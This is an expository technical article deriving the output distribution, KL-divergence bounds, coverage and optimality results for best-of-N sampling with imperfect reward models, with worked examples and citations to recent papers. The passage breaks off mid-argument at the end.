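# Best-of-N sampling with imperfect reward models: regret guarantees, KL bounds and what they assume

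## What does best-of-N sampling do?

Best-of-N sampling is a method for getting better answers from a language model without changing the model. A language model generates text partly at random, so the same prompt usually produces different answers, some better than others. Best-of-N generates N answers to one prompt, scores each with a reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. The reward model is typically a language model retrained to output a number instead of text. Its scores, which are sometimes wrong, replace human judgements of quality that would take too long to make for every answer.

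Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, write the algorithm in three steps, for a given prompt and a given N:

1. Draw N answers independently from the language model.
2. Compute the reward model's score for each answer.
3. Return the answer with the highest score.

With N = 1 this is ordinary sampling. The compute required grows in proportion to N, although the N generations can run in parallel. The procedure needs only samples and scores, so it also works on a model that the user can't access except over the internet. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, give the example of a car manufacturer that wants to adapt another company's in-car assistant to feedback from its own customers. Step 3 only compares scores, so doubling every score, or applying any other transformation that keeps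 their order, doesn't change the returned answer.

### Origin and present use

Later papers usually credit best-of-N sampling to two OpenAI projects. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's parameters towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. An appendix describes "a simple alternative to reinforcement learning", which is to sample N summaries from the model before that training and keep the one with the highest score. They tried values of N from 8 to 512. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) used the method in their best question-answering system, calling it "rejection sampling". (In statistics that name refers to a different procedure, which accepts or rejects each draw with a computed probability.) Human judges preferred its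 best-of-64 answers to those of the same model without selection 68% of the time, compared with 58% for reinforcement learning against the same reward model. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) credits a third group, Cobbe and colleagues, with the version now common in mathematics, where a trained verifier ranks candidate solutions.

The method is still in use. Anthropic's September 2025 announcement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, and 82.0% with a "high compute" procedure that sampled several attempts, discarded those that broke the visible tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. The gain of almost five points therefore comes from the filter and the selection together. Earlier that year, Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) reported 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science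 questions, using the computing budget of 256 independent samples and a learned scoring model, but said the feature was not available in the deployed product. These figures show use in benchmark runs, but not how often ordinary users receive a selected answer. Huang and colleagues also point to the method's use in the later stages of training frontier models. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, call it "widely used".

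### The terms that the theorems use

The definitions below are for one fixed prompt, which the notation omits. A policy is a probability distribution over answers. The reference policy, π_ref, is the distribution of the language model that generates the N candidates, and π_N is the distribution of the answer that best-of-N returns.

The true reward r*(y) is the quality of answer y that matters, such as whether a proof is correct or how helpful a reply is. It is not available during selection, so best-of-N uses the proxy reward r̂(y), which is the reward model's score. Researchers measure the gap between the two in several ways. The most common is the mean squared reward error ε²_RM, the average of (r̂ − r*)² over reference answers.

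The gap can be systematic rather than random. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved a summary, then checked whether their reward model scored the edited version higher. When the edits made the summary shorter, the 6.7-billion-parameter model did so only 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time. The model was biased towards length, so picking the highest-scoring of many summaries will favour long ones.

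Write J(π) for the expected true reward of a policy π. To say how well a selection rule does, one needs something to hold it against, and that is the comparator policy π*. The regret of best-of-N is

J(π*) − J(π_N),

the expected true reward that the comparator obtains and best-of-N does not. The analyst picks the comparator. It need not be the best possible policy, and nobody has to be able to run it. A demanding comparator makes for a stronger guarantee, but also one that is harder to get, because a policy that concentrates on answers the language model almost never generates is out of reach for any method that starts from samples. Sriraman and Block object that expected true reward may mean little in many practical settings, and they count wins in pairwise comparisons instead.

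The remaining definitions all concern the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y), which is the factor by which a policy makes an answer more or less probable than the language model does:

- The KL divergence of π from π_ref is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over answers drawn from π. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same.
- Coverage, C, is the average of the ratio π*/π_ref itself over answers drawn from the comparator. It equals one plus the chi-squared divergence, another standard measure of the difference between distributions.
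- Uniform coverage, C∞, is the largest value that π*/π_ref takes on any answer.

Despite the name, a large coverage number is bad news: it means that the language model rarely produces what the comparator produces. An average cannot exceed a maximum, and the average of a logarithm cannot exceed the logarithm of the average, so for any comparator

KL ≤ log C ≤ log C∞.

KL divergence, coverage and uniform coverage can differ greatly. Take a comparator that copies the language model 99% of the time and otherwise returns one particular answer, whose probability under π_ref is one in a million. Its KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats, but its coverage is about 101 and its uniform coverage about 10,000. A theorem that needs small uniform coverage is useless for this comparator, while one that needs only small coverage may still be informative. Huang and colleagues call the uniform condition "stringent".

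### The output distribution

Suppose first that no two draws get the same proxy score, which also means that the same answer practically never appears twice. This is often a fair approximation for long texts. The proxy quantile U(y) of an answer y is the probability that a fresh reference answer scores no higher than y. An answer with U = 0.9 outscores nine in ten reference answers.

Best-of-N returns y if one of the draws is y and the other N − 1 all score lower. The draws are independent, so the others all score lower with probability U(y)^(N−1). Any of the N draws could be the winner, and only one of them can be, so the probabilities add up:

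π_N(y) = N · U(y)^(N−1) · π_ref(y).

(Where answers form a continuum, both π's are densities.) The only effect of best-of-N is therefore to multiply each answer's probability by N·U^(N−1). With N = 4, the median answer becomes half as probable as before, an answer at the 90th percentile 2.9 times as probable, and one at the 99th percentile 3.9 times as probable. Answers above about the 63rd percentile become more probable, and those below it become less probable. With N = 64, this threshold rises to about the 94th percentile, and an answer at the 90th becomes about one-twelfth as probable as before sampling. The multiplier cannot exceed N because U cannot exceed 1.

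Short answers do repeat, and then the formula needs a correction. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact version with a picture of segments on a line. Lay the answers out along the interval from 0 to 1 in order of score, lowest first, and give each a segment as long as its probability. Drawing an answer then amounts to dropping a point uniformly on the interval and seeing which segment it hits. Best-of-N drops N points and returns the segment under the rightmost one. The rightmost point lies below t only if all N points do, which has probability t^N. If y's segment runs from F⁻(y) to F(y), it follows that

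π_N(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N.

Here F(y) is the probability that a reference answer scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. To recover the multiplier, factor the difference of powers, as Schweisthal and colleagues do, and divide by F(y) − F⁻(y) = π_ref(y):

π_N(y)/π_ref(y) = F^(N−1) + F^(N−2)·F⁻ + … + (F⁻)^(N−1).

The right-hand side has N terms, each at most 1, so the cap of N also holds here. When an answer has very low probability, F and F⁻ are both close to U, so each term is close to U^(N−1) and the formula approximately reduces to the first one.

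Both papers assume that different answers never share a score, but many scorers produce ties, such as a judge that marks answers from 1 to 10 or a test suite that reports only pass or fail. The cap still holds with ties, because best-of-N can return y only if y is among the N draws. Each draw is y with probability π_ref(y), so the chance that at least one of them is y is at most N·π_ref(y). This argument doesn't depend on the scores or on how the rule breaks ties, so it covers every rule that picks one of N reference draws. If the rule breaks ties at random, the exact formula changes only slightly. The answers with a given score have a total probability of F^N − (F⁻)^N, which is split among them in proportion to their reference probabilities.

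Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely as it is under the reference model. If an answer has a reference probability of one in a thousand, best-of-4 returns it at most four times in a thousand, whether it is a brilliant proof or nonsense that the reward model wrongly scores highly. A small N therefore limits the damage from rare scoring errors and the access to rare good answers by the same factor. This limit also bounds the KL divergence of best-of-N from the reference model by log N, slightly above the usual figure of log N − (N−1)/N.

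### A worked example

Suppose the language model can give only three answers to some prompt, A, B and C. It usually gives the worst one and rarely the best. The table shows how best-of-4 changes the probability of each answer, first with correct scores and then with a proxy that swaps the scores of B and C.

| Answer | Reference probability | True reward | Best-of-4, correct scores | Best-of-4, B and C swapped |
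|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.016 | 0.316 | 0.316 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.164 | 0.498 | 0.590 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.820 | 0.186 | 0.093 |
| Expected true reward | 0.086 | | 0.239 | 0.178 |

With correct scores, A, B and C rank in that order from lowest to highest, and their segments end at 0.75, 0.95 and 1. The fourth powers are 0.316, 0.815 and 1, and their successive differences give the fourth column. The multipliers are 0.42 for A, 2.49 for B and 3.71 for C, all below the cap of 4. Expected true reward rises from 0.086 for a single draw to 0.316 × 0.016 + 0.498 × 0.164 + 0.186 × 0.820 = 0.239, nearly three times as much.

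When the proxy ranks B highest, the segments end at 0.75 for A, 0.80 for C and 1 for B. The same calculation gives the last column, and the expected true reward is only 0.178. This is still twice that of a single draw, because the proxy correctly ranks A, the worst answer, last.

The difference between 0.239 and 0.178 arises because the two scorers disagree, but only in the 9.2% of runs where both B and C are among the four draws. In those runs the faulty proxy returns B instead of C and loses 0.820 − 0.164 = 0.656, and 0.092 × 0.656 is about 0.061. C is among the four draws in 18.6% of runs under either scorer, and when it is, the correct scores always return it while the swapped scores return it about half the time. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* makes the same general point that repeated sampling raises the chance that a correct solution is available but does not by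 itself ensure its selection.

Regret depends on the comparator. Against one that always returns C, with coverage and uniform coverage both equal to 1/0.05 = 20, best-of-4 has a regret of 0.581 with correct scores and 0.642 with swapped ones. Most of this regret comes from the draws rather than from scoring errors, since more than 80% of runs contain no C for any selection rule to return. A weaker comparator returns B and C half the time each, and has an expected true reward of 0.492, coverage of 6.25 and uniform coverage of 10. Against this comparator, the two regrets fall to 0.253 and 0.314.

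### Two separate questions

The KL divergence between the best-of-4 distribution and the language model is 0.42 nats with both the correct and the swapped scores. The two values differ only in the fourth decimal place, although best-of-4 earns a third more true reward with one scorer than with the other. Without ties, the values would be exactly equal, because the proxy quantile U of an answer drawn from the language model would be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 whatever the proxy measures. The multipliers N·U^(N−1) would then have the same distribution for a perfect reward model as for one that assigns each possible answer an arbitrary number. How far best-of-N moves the distribution therefore depends only on N and, where answers repeat or tie, on how probability is spread over the scores, so it can be studied without considering true reward.

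Whether best-of-N improves true quality depends on how r̂ relates to r*, especially among the high-scoring answers that a large N favours. The proxy score does not show whether true quality has improved, because it rises either way. Schweisthal and colleagues ran best-of-N with three language models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with easily checked answers. As N grew, the average score of the selected answers kept rising, but the share that were correct peaked and then fell.

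## How far does best-of-N move from the reference model?

When no two draws share a proxy score, best-of-N multiplies the probability of each answer by N·U^(N−1), where U is the answer's proxy quantile. The KL divergence of π_N from π_ref is the average logarithm of this multiplier over the answers best-of-N returns. That logarithm equals log N + (N−1)·log U, so computing the divergence only requires the average of log U over the returned answers.

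The quantile of a single draw is uniform between 0 and 1, and best-of-N returns the draw with the largest of N such quantiles. The largest has density N·u^(N−1). Integration by parts gives the average of its logarithm (the boundary term u^N·log u vanishes at both ends):

∫₀¹ N·u^(N−1)·log u du = −∫₀¹ u^(N−1) du = −1/N.

Multiplying by N − 1 and adding log N gives

KL(π_N ‖ π_ref) = log N − (N−1)/N.

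| N | log N | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 4.16 | 3.17 |
| 1,024 | 6.93 | 5.93 |

Since e^3.17 is about 24, best-of-64 makes the answers it returns about 24 times as likely, on geometric average, as they are under the reference model. It makes no answer more than 64 times as likely.

A slightly different rule, which Beirami and colleagues call "rewind-and-repeat", shows why the KL divergence of best-of-N is less than log N. This rule keeps drawing until an answer lands in the top 1/N by proxy score, which takes N draws on average. It makes every answer in the top 1/N exactly N times as likely and rules out all others, so its KL divergence is log N. Best-of-N stops after N draws even if none of them reached the top 1/N. For large N, this happens in about 37% of runs, so the KL divergence is almost one nat lower.

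Best-of-N moves away from the reference model slowly, because each doubling of N adds only roughly 0.69 nats of KL divergence. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022), reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-N would need about 60,000 draws to move that far.

### From exact value to upper bound

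For several years, researchers treated log N − (N−1)/N as the exact KL divergence of best-of-N from a language model. Beirami and colleagues list six papers that did so, beginning with one by Stiennon and colleagues. Two others are *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) and *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023). The 2023 paper puts the formula's value for best-of-64, 3.17 nats, in the same table as divergences measured by sampling from fine-tuned models.

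OpenAI stated the formula on the condition that the distribution has "no point masses", meaning that no single answer has positive probability. Language models violate this condition because they build text from a finite vocabulary, so each answer they can give has some positive probability.

Beirami and colleagues show the consequence with a model that has only two possible answers, one good and one bad, each with probability 1/2. Best-of-N returns the bad answer only if all N draws are bad, which has probability 1/2^N. The KL divergence is therefore

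log 2 − h(1/2^N), where h(x) = −x·log x − (1−x)·log(1−x).

This KL divergence is 0.13 nats at N = 2 and 0.46 at N = 4, and it never exceeds log 2, or 0.69. Once best-of-N returns the good answer almost every time, more draws barely change its output distribution. But the formula gives 3.17 nats at N = 64 and 5.93 at N = 1,024.

The same paper proves that the formula is an upper bound for any finite set of answers with distinct scores. The reason is visible in the earlier picture of segments on a line, where best-of-N returns the answer under the rightmost of N points. The position of the rightmost point has density N·v^(N−1), so its KL divergence from a uniformly placed point is exactly log N − (N−1)/N. But the user receives only the answer, and not the position of the point inside the answer's segment. Within a segment the rightmost point tends to lie towards the right-hand end. This tendency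 adds to the KL divergence of the position and not to that of the answer, and the difference between the two is

log N − (N−1)/N − KL(π_N ‖ π_ref) = Σ π_N(y)·D(y).

The sum runs over all answers, and D(y) is the KL divergence of a density proportional to v^(N−1) from a uniform density, both on y's segment. KL divergence is never negative, so the formula is an upper bound. The bound is the same for every prompt, so it also holds for the average over any set of prompts.

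In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, the KL divergence of best-of-4 was 0.42 nats, compared with 0.64 from the formula. Beirami and colleagues use another model with three answers, whose probabilities from worst to best are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Best-of-4 changes these to 0.008, 0.648 and 0.344, and the KL divergence is 0.45 nats. If the answer with probability 0.6 ranked worst instead, the KL divergence would be 0.52 nats. Best-of-4 would then return that answer in only 13% of runs instead of 65%, so its wide segment would contribute less to the gap between the formula and the KL divergence.

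Any error the formula introduced into earlier comparisons therefore counted against best-of-N. Stiennon and colleagues compared best-of-N with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, at equal average proxy reward. Human judges rated the two about equally, but the PPO policy was farther from the original model. Because the formula is an upper bound, the true distance for best-of-N is no larger than the formula's value. The same applies to the curves of win rate against the formula discussed in the next section.

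### When is the gap large?

The gap is small when the N draws rarely contain the same answer twice. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is at most

2N(N−1) · Σ π_ref(y)².

The sum is the probability that two independent draws give the same answer. N draws form N(N−1)/2 pairs, so the bound is four times the expected number of matching pairs. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the gap at N = 64 is at most 0.008 nats, and the formula's 3.17 is nearly exact. At N = 1,024 the bound rises to 2.1 nats, but it is very loose for a model with a million equally likely answers, where the true gap is below 0.0001 nats. In the paper's plots for equally likely answers, the KL divergence levels off only when N approaches the number of answers.

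The gap between the formula and the actual KL divergence is large when N is much greater than 1/ε, where ε is the language model's probability of the highest-scoring answer. Best-of-N then returns that answer nearly always, so its KL divergence approaches log(1/ε). The formula keeps rising with N, so the gap grows roughly as log(Nε).

As N grows, the KL divergence can level off and then rise again. Suppose the best of five answers has probability 1 in 10,000 and the other four share the rest equally. At N = 100, best-of-N returns the second-best answer almost every time, and the KL divergence is 1.41 nats, compared with 3.62 from the formula. It stays near this level until the best answer starts to appear among the draws. At N = 10,000 it has reached 5.67 nats, compared with 8.21 from the formula, and its limit is 9.21 nats.

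How much this matters for real language models depends on the prompt. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, still state the formula as an equality. They acknowledge in a footnote that the true value is smaller, but argue that the difference is negligible because each possible response is so improbable. This argument is reasonable for long, open-ended answers but fails for a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", which Beirami and colleagues gave to Gemma 9B, a small Google model. For prompts of this kind, the formula's value was clearly too high even when N was about 20.

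The Gemma experiment shows that the gap occurs in practice, but not how often. The paper describes its four prompts as "cherry picked". The experiment scored each answer by the model's probability of producing it, so the top-scoring answer was also the most probable one, which is when repeats are most likely. A second run, which gave shorter answers higher scores, produced similar results.

### An estimate from the returned answer

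Calculating the KL divergence exactly requires the probability and rank of every possible answer, which is impossible for ordinary text. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that requires N and one other number, the language model's probability ε of the answer that best-of-N returned:

d_N(ε) = (1−ε)^N · [log N + (N−1)·log(1−ε) − (N−1)/N] + [1−(1−ε)^N] · log([1−(1−ε)^N]/ε).

The derivation treats the returned answer as the highest-scoring one, so it occupies the segment from 1 − ε to 1. Best-of-N returns it with probability 1 − (1−ε)^N, and the last term is its exact contribution to the KL divergence. The derivation treats all the other answers as a continuum, so their contribution is the integral of N·v^(N−1)·log(N·v^(N−1)) from 0 to 1 − ε, which equals the first term.

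If ε is the probability of the highest-scoring answer, d_N(ε) is provably at least as large as the true KL divergence. In practice, the model may be able to give a higher-scoring answer than the one returned. For this case, the paper conjectures that the average of d_N(ε) over many runs is still an upper bound, and reports that this held in "tens of thousands" of randomly generated numerical tests. The paper also proves that d_N(ε) lies between zero and log N − (N−1)/N, so the estimate is never higher than the old formula.

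In the example with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the estimate at N = 4 is 0.60 nats when best-of-4 returns the worst answer, 0.42 for the middle one and 0.63 for the best. The average over runs is 0.49, closer to the true KL divergence of 0.45 than the formula's 0.64. But the estimate is below the true value when best-of-4 returns the middle answer, which happens in 65% of runs, so a single estimate is not a safe upper bound even if the conjecture is correct.

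The estimate lies between zero and the formula's value, so its standard deviation is at most half that value, or 1.6 nats at N = 64. Averaging 100 independent runs reduces this to at most 0.16 nats. Beirami and colleagues state that a number of runs proportional to log(1/δ) is enough to bring the standard deviation below δ. Their bound on the standard deviation does not support this, because averaging M runs divides the standard deviation by √M, so the required number of runs grows as 1/δ².

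### A proof that covers ties and other divergences

The proof by segments assumes a finite number of answers and no tied scores. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, removes both assumptions. The four-step proof relies mainly on the data processing inequality, which means that applying the same transformation to two random quantities cannot increase the KL divergence between them. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) shows that the inequality also holds for random transformations.

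1. Take N independent exponential random variables with mean 1. One non-decreasing function T turns each of them into a random variable with the same distribution as the score of a reference answer.
2. Because T preserves order, it turns the largest exponential into the largest of N scores. The best-of-N score and an ordinary score are therefore the results of applying T to the largest exponential and to a single one.
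3. By the data processing inequality, the KL divergence between the scores is at most the KL divergence between the exponentials. The two are equal if the scores are continuous, since T is then reversible.
4. Turn each score back into an answer. If several answers share a score, draw one of them at random in proportion to its reference probability. This is another transformation, so the KL divergence again cannot increase.

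The last step is to calculate the KL divergence between the largest of N exponentials and a single one. The ratio of their densities at x is N·(1−e^(−x))^(N−1). Substituting u = 1 − e^(−x) gives the integral at the beginning of this section, which equals log N − (N−1)/N.

Step 4 assumes that the choice among tied answers depends only on their reference probabilities, as when best-of-N picks a tied draw at random or takes the first one. The argument also works with a systematic tie-break, such as choosing the shortest answer, because this is equivalent to using a finer score with fewer ties.

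Ties make the formula inaccurate even for long texts that never repeat. With random tie-breaking, the ratio π_N/π_ref depends only on the score, so the KL divergence between the answer distributions equals that between the score distributions. (*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves the same equality for the tilted policy, which reweights the reference policy by the exponential of the score.) Suppose the scorer is a test suite that 20% of a model's programs pass. Best-of-64 returns a passing program almost every time, which makes each passing program five times as likely. The KL divergence is therefore log 5, or 1.61 nats, about half of the formula's 3.17. The footnote by Gui and colleagues does not cover this case, because the error remains however improbable each program is.

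Mroueh's proof also works for other measures of the difference between two distributions, since many of them satisfy the data processing inequality. For any convex function f with f(1) = 0, the average of f(π_N/π_ref) over reference answers is at most

∫₀¹ f(N·u^(N−1)) du.

Different choices of f produce most of the bounds in the following table. The Rényi divergence requires a separate but similar calculation.

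| Measure | Bound for best-of-N | N = 4 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of π_N from π_ref | log N − (N−1)/N | 0.64 | 3.17 |
| KL divergence of π_ref from π_N | N − 1 − log N | 1.61 | 58.84 |
| Chi-squared divergence | (N−1)²/(2N−1) | 1.29 | 31.25 |
| Total variation | (1/N)^(1/(N−1)) − (1/N)^(N/(N−1)) | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Hellinger distance (squared) | 2(√N−1)²/(N+1) | 0.40 | 1.51 |
| Rényi divergence of order α | log(N^α/(α(N−1)+1))/(α−1) | 0.83 (α = 2) | 3.47 (α = 2) |

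The values are exact when scores are continuous, and upper bounds otherwise. Total variation is the largest change in the probability of any set of answers. At N = 4, the share of answers with a given property, such as containing an error, can rise or fall by at most 47 percentage points.

At N = 64, best-of-N can look close to the reference model by the usual KL divergence and extremely far from it by the reverse one. The usual divergence averages over the answers that best-of-N returns, and is moderate because none of them becomes more than 64 times as likely. The reverse divergence averages over answers from the reference model, many of which best-of-64 almost never returns. The answer with the median reward, for example, becomes about 10^17 times less likely. The papers discussed here use the usual direction unless otherwise stated.

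*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a corresponding KL bound for soft best-of-N, which a later section covers.

### The average squared ratio

Proofs about regret use the average of the squared ratio π_N/π_ref over reference answers. For continuous scores, the ratio is N·U^(N−1) with U uniform between 0 and 1, so

average of (π_N/π_ref)² = ∫₀¹ N²·u^(2N−2) du = N²/(2N−1).

The quantity N²/(2N−1) is just above N/2 + 1/4. It equals 2.29 at N = 4, 32.3 at N = 64 and 512.3 at N = 1,024. As it should, it also equals one plus the chi-squared divergence in Mroueh's table, since (N−1)²/(2N−1) + 1 = N²/(2N−1).

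The average squared ratio over reference answers, N²/(2N−1), equals the average ratio over the answers that best-of-N returns. This second average is the definition of coverage, so it is the coverage C of best-of-N as the comparator policy. At N = 64, KL ≤ log C ≤ log C∞ becomes 3.17 ≤ 3.47 ≤ 4.16.

With repeated answers or tied scores, N²/(2N−1) is only an upper bound on the average squared ratio. In the model with two equally likely answers, the average is 1.77 at N = 4, below the bound of 2.29, and it never exceeds 2 for any N. An upper bound is enough for regret proofs, which use it to limit how much best-of-N can magnify an average scoring error. One line in Mroueh's appendix has an equals sign where discrete scores require "at most", but this doesn't affect the theorem.

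### What the bound assumes, and what it leaves open

All of these results assume that the N draws are independent. Suppose instead that there are two draws, and whenever one has quantile U, the other has quantile 1 − U. Each draw still follows the language model's distribution, but the better of the two always comes from the top half. Every answer there becomes twice as likely, so the KL divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the bound from the formula for N = 2 is only 0.19 nats. Methods that deliberately make the candidates differ can therefore exceed the bound, although the weaker limit of log N still applies.

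The KL bound holds whether or not the scores are accurate. If each answer has a fixed score and no two answers tie, the KL divergence from the reference model is the same whatever the proxy measures. Even a rule that returns the worst of 64 answers has a divergence of 3.17 nats. If the proxy instead picks a new random number each time it scores an answer, the winner is a random draw from the reference model and the divergence is zero.

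Beirami and colleagues regard a small KL divergence as desirable because it implies that the model largely keeps its existing capabilities. But a small change can still make the model worse or achieve nothing. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* proves that in reinforcement learning, if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, so that extreme errors are not rare enough, a policy can get an arbitrarily high proxy reward under a KL penalty without being any better than the original model.

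Two cases show the range of outcomes for best-of-4. If the top 37% of answers by proxy score are correct and all others are wrong, best-of-4 raises the share of correct answers from 37% to 84%. If the top 37% are wrong and all others are correct, it lowers the share from 63% to 16%. The KL divergence from the reference model is 0.64 nats in both cases if no scores are tied.

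## Is best-of-N optimal when the scores are right?

If the proxy reward equals the true reward, no rule that picks one of N draws can beat best-of-N on expected true reward, because best-of-N always returns the best of those draws. But selection also moves the output distribution away from the reference model, and some other policy might have a higher expected reward at the same KL divergence. The usual test of optimality therefore compares best-of-N with the policy that has the highest expected reward at a given KL divergence.

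### The tilted policy

That policy reweights the reference model by the exponential of the reward:

π_λ(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r*(y)/λ)/Z,

where Z is the average of exp(r*/λ) over reference answers. A high temperature λ leaves the reference model almost unchanged, and a low one concentrates the policy on the best answers.

To see why this policy is optimal, take logarithms, which gives r* = λ·log(π_λ/π_ref) + λ·log Z. Averaging over the answers of any policy π and subtracting λ·KL(π ‖ π_ref) from both sides gives

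J(π) − λ·KL(π ‖ π_ref) = λ·log Z − λ·KL(π ‖ π_λ).

This is the identity in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), up to notation. The term λ·log Z is the same for every policy, and the last term is zero only if π is the tilted policy. If π has the same KL divergence from the reference model as π_λ, it follows that

J(π_λ) − J(π) = λ·KL(π ‖ π_λ).

A policy with a smaller KL divergence falls short by more than the right-hand side. So no other policy within the same KL limit achieves as much reward as π_λ, and varying λ gives the frontier of reward against KL divergence. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) also uses the relation in reverse to show that a policy within the limit whose reward is within ε of the optimum has a KL divergence of at most ε/λ from the tilted policy.

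Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty trains a model toward π_λ. Sampling from π_λ directly is impractical because Z is an average over every possible answer. Soft best-of-N, covered in a later section, approximates π_λ.

### Win rate

Gui and colleagues measure quality by win rate instead of expected reward because preference judgements show only which of two answers is better. Any transformation of the reward that keeps the answers in the same order therefore fits the judgements equally well.

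Without ties, an answer with quantile U beats a fresh reference answer with probability U. The win rate of a policy is therefore the average of U over its answers, which for best-of-N is

∫₀¹ u·N·u^(N−1) du = N/(N+1).

The same result follows from symmetry. The N draws and the fresh answer are N + 1 independent samples from one distribution, so the fresh answer is the best of them with probability 1/(N+1).

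Finding the highest possible win rate at a given KL divergence is the earlier problem with U in place of the reward. The solution is again a tilted policy, which multiplies each answer's probability by e^(cU)/Z, with c = 1/λ. Since U is uniform, Z = (e^c − 1)/c, and the policy has

win rate = 1/(1 − e^(−c)) − 1/c,
KL divergence = c·(win rate) − log((e^c − 1)/c).

Setting this KL divergence equal to log N − (N−1)/N gives the comparison below.

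| N | Win rate of best-of-N | Highest win rate at the same KL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 8 | 88.9% | 89.0% |
| 16 | 94.1% | 94.1% |

The gap is below one percentage point even at N = 2, where it is largest, and Gui and colleagues call best-of-N "essentially optimal". The two policies are similar because log U is close to U − 1 when U is near 1, so U^(N−1) is almost an exponential function of U for the high-scoring answers that best-of-N mostly returns.

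The calculation assumes that scores are continuous. If answers can repeat but different answers have different scores, an appendix to the paper shows that the win rate differs from N/(N+1) by at most N times the probability that two independent draws are the same answer, which is tiny for long answers. Ties between different answers are a bigger problem. In the earlier example of a test suite that 20% of programs pass, the program that best-of-64 returns beats a newly sampled one 80% of the time and otherwise ties. Counting ties as half, the win rate is 90%, compared with 98.5% from the formula.

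Gui and colleagues also ran experiments in which the scores were right by construction, because the same reward model ranked the draws and judged the results. On dialogue prompts, best-of-8 achieved a high win rate with little change in answer length. Models fine-tuned with DPO or IPO, two methods that train directly on pairs of answers, nearly doubled the average length when they reached win rates comparable to those of a model trained to imitate best-of-N. The estimated KL divergence did not reflect these length differences, so a model can have a good trade-off between win rate and KL and still change other features of the text.

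### Expected reward

Win rate doesn't measure how much better the winning response is. Gui and colleagues accept that it is the wrong measure when rewards have an absolute scale. In that case, best-of-N can be far from optimal.

The example with answers A, B and C in the first section uses the probabilities and rewards from a figure in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025). In that figure, best-of-N stays visibly below the frontier until N is about 50. At N = 4, best-of-N has an expected reward of 0.239, while the tilted policy with the same KL divergence has 0.318. Best-of-4 uses only the order of the scores, so it raises the probability of B from 20% to 50%, although B is worth only a fifth as much as C. It raises C from 5% to 19%. The tilted policy raises C to 34% and keeps B close to its original probability, at 19%. At N = 50, both policies return C more than 90% of the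 time, and the expected rewards are 0.770 for best-of-N and 0.778 for the tilted policy.

Best-of-N is exactly optimal for some rewards. It coincides with a tilted policy if N·U^(N−1) is proportional to exp(r*/λ), which means that

r* = b + λ(N−1)·log U

for some constant b. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* proves that, without ties, this is the only such case. The constant b is the highest possible reward, and the amount by which an answer falls short of it follows an exponential distribution. If this holds for one N it holds for all of them, with λ proportional to 1/(N−1).

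Best-of-N also matches the tilted policy exactly when rewards are pass-or-fail, a case the theorem excludes because such rewards tie. With random tie-breaking, best-of-N only moves probability from failing answers to passing ones, in proportion to their reference probabilities. The tilted policy does the same, so for each N, some λ gives the same policy.

How close best-of-N comes to the frontier thus depends on how rewards are distributed over the reference model's answers. The table shows best-of-N's gain in expected reward over a single draw, as a share of the tilted policy's gain at the same KL divergence.

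| Distribution of rewards | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Exponential tail below a maximum | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Uniform | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Normal | 91% | 92% | 93% |
| Exponential tail above a minimum | 68% | 72% | 75% |
| Answers A, B and C | 66% | 83% | 99.5% |

The claim that best-of-N is nearly optimal for win rate corresponds to the uniform row, because quantiles are uniform however the original rewards are distributed. It does not carry over to expected reward when a few answers are much better than the rest. With an exponential upper tail, best-of-N misses about a third of the available gain at N = 4 and still misses a quarter at N = 64.

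Yang and colleagues report a result more favourable to best-of-N. In randomly generated models with more than 1,000 possible outputs, its KL divergence from the tilted policy never exceeded 0.01 nats for any N up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, it stayed below 0.5 nats. However, their rewards are logarithms of randomly generated probabilities. If those probabilities are rescaled uniform random numbers, the rewards have almost exactly the exponential lower tail for which best-of-N is optimal. The test is therefore weak evidence about rewards with a long upper tail.

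### Very long answers

Yang and colleagues also prove a result about expected reward in a simplified setting with long answers. Each answer is a sequence of m tokens, the units of text that a language model generates. The model draws each token independently from the same distribution p, and the answer's total reward is the sum of a fixed reward for each token. The number of sampled answers grows exponentially with length, as N = e^(mδ) for some constant δ.

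In this model, the reward depends only on how often each token occurs. The argument then runs as follows:

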